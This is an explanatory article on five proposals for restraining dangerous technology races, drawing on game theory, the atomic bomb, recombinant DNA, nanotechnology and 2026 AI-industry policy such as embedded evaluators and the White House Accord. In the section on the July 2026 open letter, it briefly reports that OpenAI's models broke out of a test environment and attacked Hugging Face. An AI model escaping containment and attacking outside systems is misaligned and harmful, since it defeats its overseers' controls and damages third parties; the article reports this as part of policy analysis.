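# Five proposals for restraining a dangerous technology race: self-regulation, an international agency, broad distribution, treaties and unilateral restraint

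## What a dangerous technology race is, and the five proposals

A technology race is a contest in which rival states, companies or laboratories each hurry, and accept more risk, because another may develop the technology first. Nuclear weapons set off such a race in the 1940s, and people have since feared or observed others in biological weapons, molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence (AI). The first to hold any of these technologies might gain a great deal of wealth or military power, but an accident or misuse could harm people who had no part in the race.

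Proposals for restraining such races tend to fall into five types. Researchers could govern themselves, states could create an international agency, the holder of the technology could give it to everyone, rivals could sign a binding treaty, or one rival could hold back alone and hope others follow. Each proposal is based on some view of why the race happens.

### Why rivals race towards something they fear

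Writing about AI in 2011, Shulman and Armstrong argued that the core of the problem is that the winner would get the benefits of being first, while all of humanity would bear the risk of a catastrophic accident. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shortcut in testing is worth 15 to the rival that takes it but adds a one-in-ten chance of an accident in which each of ten rivals would lose 100. That rival's own expected loss is 10, so it still gains by taking the shortcut. But the combined expected loss of all ten rivals is 100, against a gain of 15.

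Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI might make the prize unusually large. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a lead of several years is possible even when spies and allies pass on secrets. If AI systems began to design their own successors at increasing speed (an "intelligence explosion"), a rival only months behind might be many generations of technology behind. They added that the powers most optimistic or most careless about the risk would be the most likely to lead.

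This is reasoning about incentives, and there is little historical evidence to test it against. The physicists of the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable. So, as Shulman and Armstrong point out, we can learn little from the episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious chance of global catastrophe.

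The rivals need not be enemies. In a scenario from *Unbounding the Future*, a book on the Foresight Institute's website, Japan, Europe and the United States are at peace when Japan builds the first machine for assembling molecules. Commercial rivalry leads each to keep its methods secret. Military planners have to prepare for what other powers could do, whatever those powers intend, and they find more and more ways that one with better technology could safely strike first. The former allies then enter an arms race. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how states behave, but it describes how they could all join a race that none of them wants.

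### Two games

Game theorists use two simple games to separate the reasons for racing. In both, two rivals each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

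In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If its rival shows restraint, a side gets 5 for racing and 3 for restraint. If its rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint.

Trusting the other side to restrain does not make restraint the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint then yields 3*p* on average, and racing yields 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of racing is 1 + *p*, which is always positive and rises from 1 when the other side is certain to race to 2 when it is certain to restrain.

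The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here the lone racer earns 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so a rival that expects the other to hold back has no reason to race. But a rival that restrains itself alone still gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other holds back, restraint earns 4*p* on average and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3. When *p* is 1/2, racing is better, with an average of 2.5 against 2. When *p* is 9/10, restraint is better, with 3.6 against 2.9. Two rivals who both want restraint can still end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

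Both games assume that a race by everyone is a bad outcome, but not all specialists agree. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes both views. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do most kinds of valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge one another's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the hazard, because rivals under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. The Foresight scenario, in which rivalry immediately leads to secrecy, gives some reason to think it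 would.

### The five proposals, and what each would change

A proposal for restraint can change four parts of these games: the prize for racing, the penalty for racing, what each side knows about the other, and what each side expects the other to do.

- Under self-government, researchers or laboratories set rules and enforce them among themselves, without legal compulsion. They try mainly to change what each expects of the others, since a laboratory that sees its rivals keep the same limits has less reason to hurry.
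- An international agency is a standing body, created by states, that inspects, licenses or itself runs a technology. Inspection changes what the rivals know, and an agency that runs the technology also takes the prize out of any single rival's hands.
- With broad distribution, the holder hands the technology to many states or to everyone, early enough that nobody can dominate. The aim is to shrink the prize for arriving first.
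- In a binding treaty, states promise one another to limit or forbid a technology, and attach consequences to a breach (secretly or openly doing what the agreement forbids). The treaty changes the penalty for racing, and it needs verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, to make that penalty credible.
- In unilateral restraint, one rival holds back without waiting for another to agree to do the same. It tries to change what the other side expects, by offering conduct as evidence where a promise might not convince.

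In the prisoner's dilemma, changing expectations achieves nothing, because racing is the better choice at every value of *p*. If a real race has that form, self-regulation and unilateral restraint will fail unless they also change the prize or the penalty. In a stag hunt, the same two proposals could be enough without those changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty must lower the racer's payoff by more than 2 to make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty for each breach caught must exceed 4, and if they catch a quarter, it must exceed 8. The penalty must also come while it can still harm the racer. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a state which secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any later sanctions.

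Shrinking the prize can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint has an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing has one of 1 + 1.5*p*. Restraint is then the better choice when *p* is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. Broad distribution might therefore remove the temptation to race, but each side would still need a good deal of confidence in the other.

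These technologies are dual use, meaning that the same materials or knowledge serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and this makes all four parts harder to change. Shulman and Armstrong described AI as a dual-use technology in which small advances bring large economic and humanitarian gains, so that even a state with no hostile plans gives up some benefits when the dangerous uses are limited. Dual use also makes inspection harder, since a laboratory working on medicines or software may look much like one working on weapons.

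### How many actors each proposal needs

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single defector or small group can defeat it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters, legislators or countries. A local strategy needs only one actor with enough talent, will and money for a particular task.

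Yudkowsky thought local strategies were generally the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than pushing through a global political change. Majoritarian strategies take enormous effort and often decades. They also work only if no single defector can do catastrophic damage worldwide, which he thought depends on the technology and not on anyone's choice. He thought that slowing a dangerous technology was a difficult majoritarian task, and that halting one tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

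Some of the five proposals do not fit neatly into a single class, majoritarian or unanimous. Self-regulation is majoritarian if one careless laboratory can do only limited harm, because most of the danger goes away when most researchers keep the rules. It becomes unanimous if one laboratory could ruin everyone. A treaty to slow a technology can probably work with most of the capable states, but a treaty to ban it outright needs all of them. Similarly, a majority of states could found an international agency, but any capable state outside its reach could undo its work.

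Broad distribution and unilateral restraint both begin as local strategies, which may explain some of their appeal. A single holder can give a technology away, and a single state can stop its own programme, but the results depend on others. If each recipient of a distributed technology could cause a catastrophe alone, safety would require good conduct from every one of them. If one rival stops, the rest remain in the race. Yudkowsky made a related point about AI systems whose designers deliberately cap their abilities: unless capped systems can defeat or prevent uncapped ones, they do not affect the outcome, which still depends on when someone builds an uncapped system.

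His own preferred strategy, which is not among the five, was the local task of making sure that the first system to make a sharp jump in machine intelligence was safe. He thought that such jumps were likely and that the first system to make one might settle the outcome for everybody. His strategy replaces the problem of restraining rivals with a technical problem that, on his account, somebody must solve at the first attempt.

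### The same choices before modern AI

People had argued over these options for decades before today's AI companies existed. Much of the argument concerned molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom. Its machines would build more machines like themselves, so production could grow exponentially. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, the first discussion of safeguards for self-replicating molecular systems appeared in *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler.

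After a chapter on the dangers, Drexler considered ways to stop development in a chapter called "Strategies and Survival". Individual researchers could refuse to do the work, but others would carry it on. A country could suppress the research by law, but he expected that this would hand the lead to a more repressive state. This objection describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the side that restrains alone gets the payoff of 0. He also doubted that anyone could secure a worldwide ban. Because he found no safe way to stop, he favoured continued development in which democracies kept the lead, cooperated where they could, and built defences against the new weapons.

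Twenty years later, in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, the US naval intelligence officer Vandermolen (2006) more formally compared four options for the United States: control imposed by Washington, control by an international body, no regulation, and a ban. He chose the international body. He expected that anyone with the technology could build up an arsenal in weeks or months, so sudden arms races might break out repeatedly.

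Vandermolen rejected American control for technical and diplomatic reasons. Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India were all researching nanotechnology, and a programme closed to foreigners could fall behind rivals that drew on scientists everywhere. If the programme succeeded, the United States would be the only power with the technology, and its standing abroad would suffer badly.

He thought the riskiest course was to leave the matter to markets and to self-regulation by governments and companies, "a strategy of hope". He expected that several programmes would probably succeed at different times, and that whoever was ahead would be the least willing to accept rules that would make it lose its lead. He compared the policy to giving every country nuclear reactors and assuming that none would make bombs. The hands-off position persists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists it first among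 three prominent proposals for AI and describes it as removing all restraints on development and dissemination.

Vandermolen thought the ban, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in a 2000 essay, would fail because it would be hard to verify and because the technology had peaceful as well as military uses. Molecular manufacturing would need no exotic materials that inspectors could detect from a distance. Almost everyone would want it, especially poor countries, since it could supply clean water, housing and power. A ban would push the work into countries that did not comply. Countries that complied would have no defence against a hostile state with the technology, unless they broke the ban themselves by running secret programmes.

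His case for the international body is weaker than his case against the alternatives. He admitted that such a body would be "supremely difficult" to establish and maintain, and that its work would be very hard to keep secure. Verification also remains a problem, because groups that refused to comply would hide their projects from an agency just as they would under a ban. He relied on the agency distributing safe "nanofactories", which would leave most countries little reason to run their own programmes. That is a reasonable answer for states that want the technology's benefits, but it does much less to restrain a state that wants to dominate.

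Vandermolen's comparison includes all five proposals, though he combined several of them. He made self-regulation part of his hands-off approach and broad distribution part of his plan for an agency. Joy's version of the ban would start with a voluntary moratorium among scientists and end in international law. Its model was America's unilateral abandonment of biological weapons research.

### The AI race in October 2026

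As of October 2026, the main companies competing to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The main rival states are the United States and China, the pair Kreps and colleagues focused on in September 2025. Brundage already saw companies cutting corners on safety under commercial pressure at that time, and warned that the consequences would grow more serious as the systems became more capable.

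## Self-government by researchers and laboratories

The companies in this race have mostly offered to govern themselves, at least until legislators act. One argument for letting them do so is that people who work on a technology usually see its dangers first. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before any government had a bomb programme. Another is that outsiders who write rules early may regulate the wrong thing, because nobody yet knows what form the danger will take.

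Researchers who agree among themselves can move in weeks or months and change their rules when the evidence changes. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to a technology of strategic importance, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He also thought that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main risks.

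### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February 1939, before anyone had published a measurement of those neutrons, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals.

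In early March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group. Fermi thought a bomb was a remote prospect and disliked secrecy, but he went along with colleagues who wanted to delay publication. The Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot's group published its own detection in *Nature* on 18 March.

Szilard's circle tried once more at the end of March, when Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists in the United States, Britain and France withhold further results. The British response was encouraging, but Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press already had related findings. His group was also ahead and stood to lose the credit. On 22 April the group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).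 By then the Columbia physicists had gone ahead with their own papers. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about the uses of uranium.

The campaign did better in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Fermi found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist working through the National Research Council, persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission for review before printing them. Authors agreed to hold back sensitive papers, including work on plutonium, until after the war.

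Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite in 1941 and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), suggested that publishing Fermi's figure could have corrected the mistake. Later historians, among them Mark Walker, give the error less weight because another German physicist had identified the impurities and army officials judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

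The plan needed everyone's cooperation, which made it a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, and in 1939 a single refusal in Paris defeated it. By 1940 the physicists who mattered to Breit's scheme were mostly on one side of the war and published in a few journals. But Szilard never tried to restrain his own side, and in August 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research. Although his campaign is reasonable evidence that scientists can withhold knowledge from an enemy, it does little to show that they would also stop racing that enemy.

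### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists restrained themselves in 1974. The year before, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had shown how to splice foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin, or DNA from a tumour virus, and escape from the laboratory. Paul Berg of Stanford, who had already put off his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus, led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the question. The committee met in April 1974 and published a letter in *Science* that July.

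The letter's eleven signatories asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere observed the pause.

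In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone was hurt. The participants agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

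The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary open bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also graded the bacteria. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, EK2 was a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions, and EK3 was a strain whose weakness further tests had confirmed. Inserting random fragments of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because primate DNA seemed the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. The guidelines banned some work, including inserting genes for potent toxins and releasing altered organisms into the environment.

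Most researchers complied, and their circumstances made it fairly easy. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew one another. Most depended on public grants, which NIH could withdraw, so the guidelines already had some official force. The full pause had lasted only about seven months, and breaking it would not yet have earned much money.

Commercial pressure arrived soon afterwards. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team said that it destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Genentech, founded in 1976, did not depend on NIH grants and built its insulin gene chemically, which let it avoid the strictest requirements. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as experience made the original fears look exaggerated, so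 the original rules were never tested against a large industry.

Asilomar also did nothing to restrain governments. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet biologists attended at about the time their government was setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Nanotechnologists tried to write a code of conduct before the technology existed. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, in 1999, and the resulting Foresight Guidelines appeared in 2000 and were later revised. Under these guidelines, developers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They should make copying depend on something the environment does not supply, such as an artificial fuel, and should prevent the machines from evolving.

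Designers can easily accept a limit on a machine nobody can build yet, and those who accept it early may never come to depend on the dangerous version. But no developer has had to give up a working product to comply with the guidelines, so their record provides almost no evidence about whether developers would follow a voluntary code under competitive pressure. The guidelines also deal mainly with accidents, and someone who wanted a weapon could ignore them.

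### What AI companies proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their companies had working products and were competing intensely. The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that endorsed the letter.

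The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's company xAI was absent.

The signatories accepted no obligation to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. The cautious wording probably helped the organisers gather so many names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that "emerging risks" was vague enough to refer to either today's security failures or AI replacing humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning.

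#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic went further in September by making a promise about its own conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in the evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do so too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

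Much of the dangerous work now takes place inside private companies, on models the public has never seen. Neither the physicists nor the biologists had to deal with this problem on the same scale. Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could check whether a company follows its own rules while it trains a model, long before release. If rival companies believe the evaluators' reports, they could also have a reason to expect restraint from one another.

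On 15 October Anthropic announced its first full arrangement, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their publications but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

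Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, and Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires those supervisors and that their oversight is backed by large fines. Karpf expected that poorly paid evaluators would apply for jobs at the companies they were checking, and that well-paid ones would depend on the industry's money. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect and says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially.

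Karpf's objection is strongest when an evaluator's findings would do the company serious harm, because the company then has the most reason to end the arrangement. The right to publish offers some protection, since the public and Anthropic's rivals would find out if METR left or complained. But publicity is the only penalty, and it may not stop a company that thinks it is about to win.

#### The White House Accord

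On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". It sets out four layers of control:

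- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The signatories also agreed to meet to set common standards, and acknowledged that it might later make sense to write the steps into law. They accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

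Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still claim to comply. Breaking a public promise may carry some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated companies that broke their own privacy policies as having deceived consumers, but nobody has tested that approach on a promise like this one. NIH had more power over biologists in 1976 because it could stop their grants.

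#### The proposals of 30 November

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and pacing of the most capable models.

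UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives some of the details. Companies would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, and a regulator could block a release. A company that trained a much more powerful model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The law would also forbid companies to train or deploy models above capability thresholds set by the regulator without adequate safeguards. These rules would be binding only if Congress passed them. Amodei announced some voluntary first steps at Anthropic, including a delay to its next training run.

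Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They want evolving limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had controlled the risks of one tier of capability before moving to the next. It would first have to show that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which would make a shared limit hard to apply. UA.News reported that the proposal gives government no role and sets no penalty for a breach. That makes it closer to pure self-government than Amodei's.

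### Rivals outside the group, and commercial pressure

The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' statement fits a stag hunt just as well, since a side that restrains itself alone gets nothing in either game. Credible evaluators might be enough to bring about a joint slowdown if the companies prefer one to winning. But if each company would rather race while the others wait, evaluators can only report that someone has broken the agreement.

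Even in a stag hunt, restraint is harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose that one defector is enough to ruin restraint for everybody, and that each rival independently keeps its word with a probability of 0.9. If a company has three rivals, the probability that all of them hold back is about 0.73, which is above the two-thirds threshold for restraint in the stag hunt described earlier. With four rivals it falls to about 0.66, just below the threshold. Real companies do not act independently and nobody knows the true probabilities, but this effect may help explain why self-government has worked best among small groups.

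The AI group is already too large on these assumptions, and important developers are missing from it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord. No Chinese developer signed either, and Axios reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were helping China catch up. A laboratory that ignored the biologists' pause in the 1970s might have caused an accident but could hardly have gained a decisive lead, whereas an AI company that ignores a slowdown might do both.

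Far more money is also at stake than in 1974. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News. Investors who paid for rapid growth may not tolerate a long delay, although a six-week delay evidently did not stop Amodei. Altman and Brockman accept the general point, having argued that without common guidelines, a careful company would lose out to competitors that disregard the risks.

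Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in adopting them. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators gives this some support. But a company gives up fairly little by adopting evaluators, and may recruit better staff as a result. It gives up much more by slowing down, and the recruiting advantage would have to be very large to make up for that. As thezvi objected, a company that stays at the front to set an example also encourages its rivals to race.

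### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown might be illegal even if every company wanted one. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually rule deals between competitors to limit output illegal without asking whether they had good effects. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that it was up to Congress to weigh the benefits of competition.

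AI companies that agreed to delay their next models for safety could face much the same objection. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also named antitrust as an obstacle.

Antitrust law leaves companies some room for self-regulation. Courts tend to judge common safety standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. A company may decide on its own to slow down, and competitors may jointly petition the government for rules, as the employees did in July. The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Approval gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, but it is unclear whether an agreement to slow down would qualify.

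The biologists of 1974 had little to fear from such a law, since they were academics postponing experiments. For AI companies, a firm agreement on pace would do the most to change what each expects of the others, but it is also the measure they can least safely agree on in private. This weakens the claim that they can act in weeks. They can exchange evaluators and safety methods quickly, but they probably need a government's approval to slow down together.

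### Whether leaders write rules to protect themselves

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, usually at their competitors' expense. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the charge in 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would revive it. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised changes, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

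Karpf makes a related charge but draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it. Since Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Karpf regards self-government as a form of capture and wants tougher enforcement by regulators who are independent of the industry.

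Amodei has answered part of this in his proposals. His June plan would require testing only for models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare small developers. In November he wrote that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would probably not ask for either. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas AI companies are arguing for regulation in public.

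The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to judge. It would slow the company with the strongest model most, because that company gains most from using its model in its own research. But if every company must wait equally long, the leader may keep its place and face less risk of being suddenly overtaken. A rule can protect both the public and the leading company, so evidence about Amodei's motives won't settle whether the rule is good. It matters more who sets the thresholds and whether they can stop Anthropic's own models.

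### Alternatives to Amodei's plan

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that constant talk of catastrophe frightens people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest. Nvidia has one too, since a slowdown might reduce its chip sales. His argument about investment is plausible for ordinary reliability, which improves as companies find and fix faults in products people use, but it is less convincing for a model that becomes dangerous during training, before its release.

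Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the Accord, which leaves each company responsible for its own models. He praised its controls and audits as "a significant positive step". He also called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, Hindustan Times reported. The Accord largely avoids the antitrust problem because each company still decides its own pace, but it relies on every company to notice the danger in its own model and accept what it loses by waiting.

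Others object that Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. For now, Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and no outside body could compel it to act on its conclusion.

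## An international agency

The companies' plans mostly leave them to judge their own conduct. An international agency would give that job to a body that belongs to no single rival. People use the phrase for three rather different bodies:

- An operating agency owns the dangerous activity and runs it, and nobody else may.
- An inspecting agency leaves the activity in national hands and checks that no one misuses it.
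- An advisory body studies the technology and publishes what it learns, but cannot enter a laboratory or stop a project.

An advisory body does the least to restrain a race, because it can only change what rivals believe about the danger.

### The plan to own the dangerous work

The United States proposed an operating agency for atomic energy in 1946, when it had the world's only atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In March, the two groups published their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

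The consultants started from the dual-use problem. Uranium goes through many of the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. If countries ran all the plants themselves and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage and work out what the operators intended. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes the consultants' other objections. Inspection on that scale would take many experts, and able scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others. The crowd of foreign inspectors would annoy every host country, including the United States. Countries that suspected one another would also have a strong motive for starting secret programmes.

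The consultants therefore wanted to stop countries from doing the dangerous work themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counts three kinds of work as dangerous: obtaining the raw materials, building and running the production plants, and research on explosives. An Atomic Development Authority would do all three. Countries could still do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor, with a licence from the Authority.

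This would make a breach easy to recognise, because any national uranium mine or plutonium reactor would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The consultants also expected inspection to become manageable once countries stopped competing to build the same plants. The Authority would do its own research to keep its staff ahead of potential cheats and to attract good scientists.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions proved unreliable. The consultants thought that uranium occurred in few enough places for one body to control it, but prospectors later found it where nobody had expected. They also thought that producers could "denature" reactor fuel, contaminating it so that it would still generate power but would be hard to use in a bomb. Wu noted in 1972 that nobody had yet shown this to work in practice. Many national reactors counted as "safe" because their fuel would be denatured, so the boundary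 between safe and dangerous work was less firm than it looked.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The version Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 kept an Authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities and license the rest, but he weakened its control over mines after mining executives and an engineer on his own team objected. The Authority would have "dominion" over ores, which might mean supervising a national mine without taking it over.

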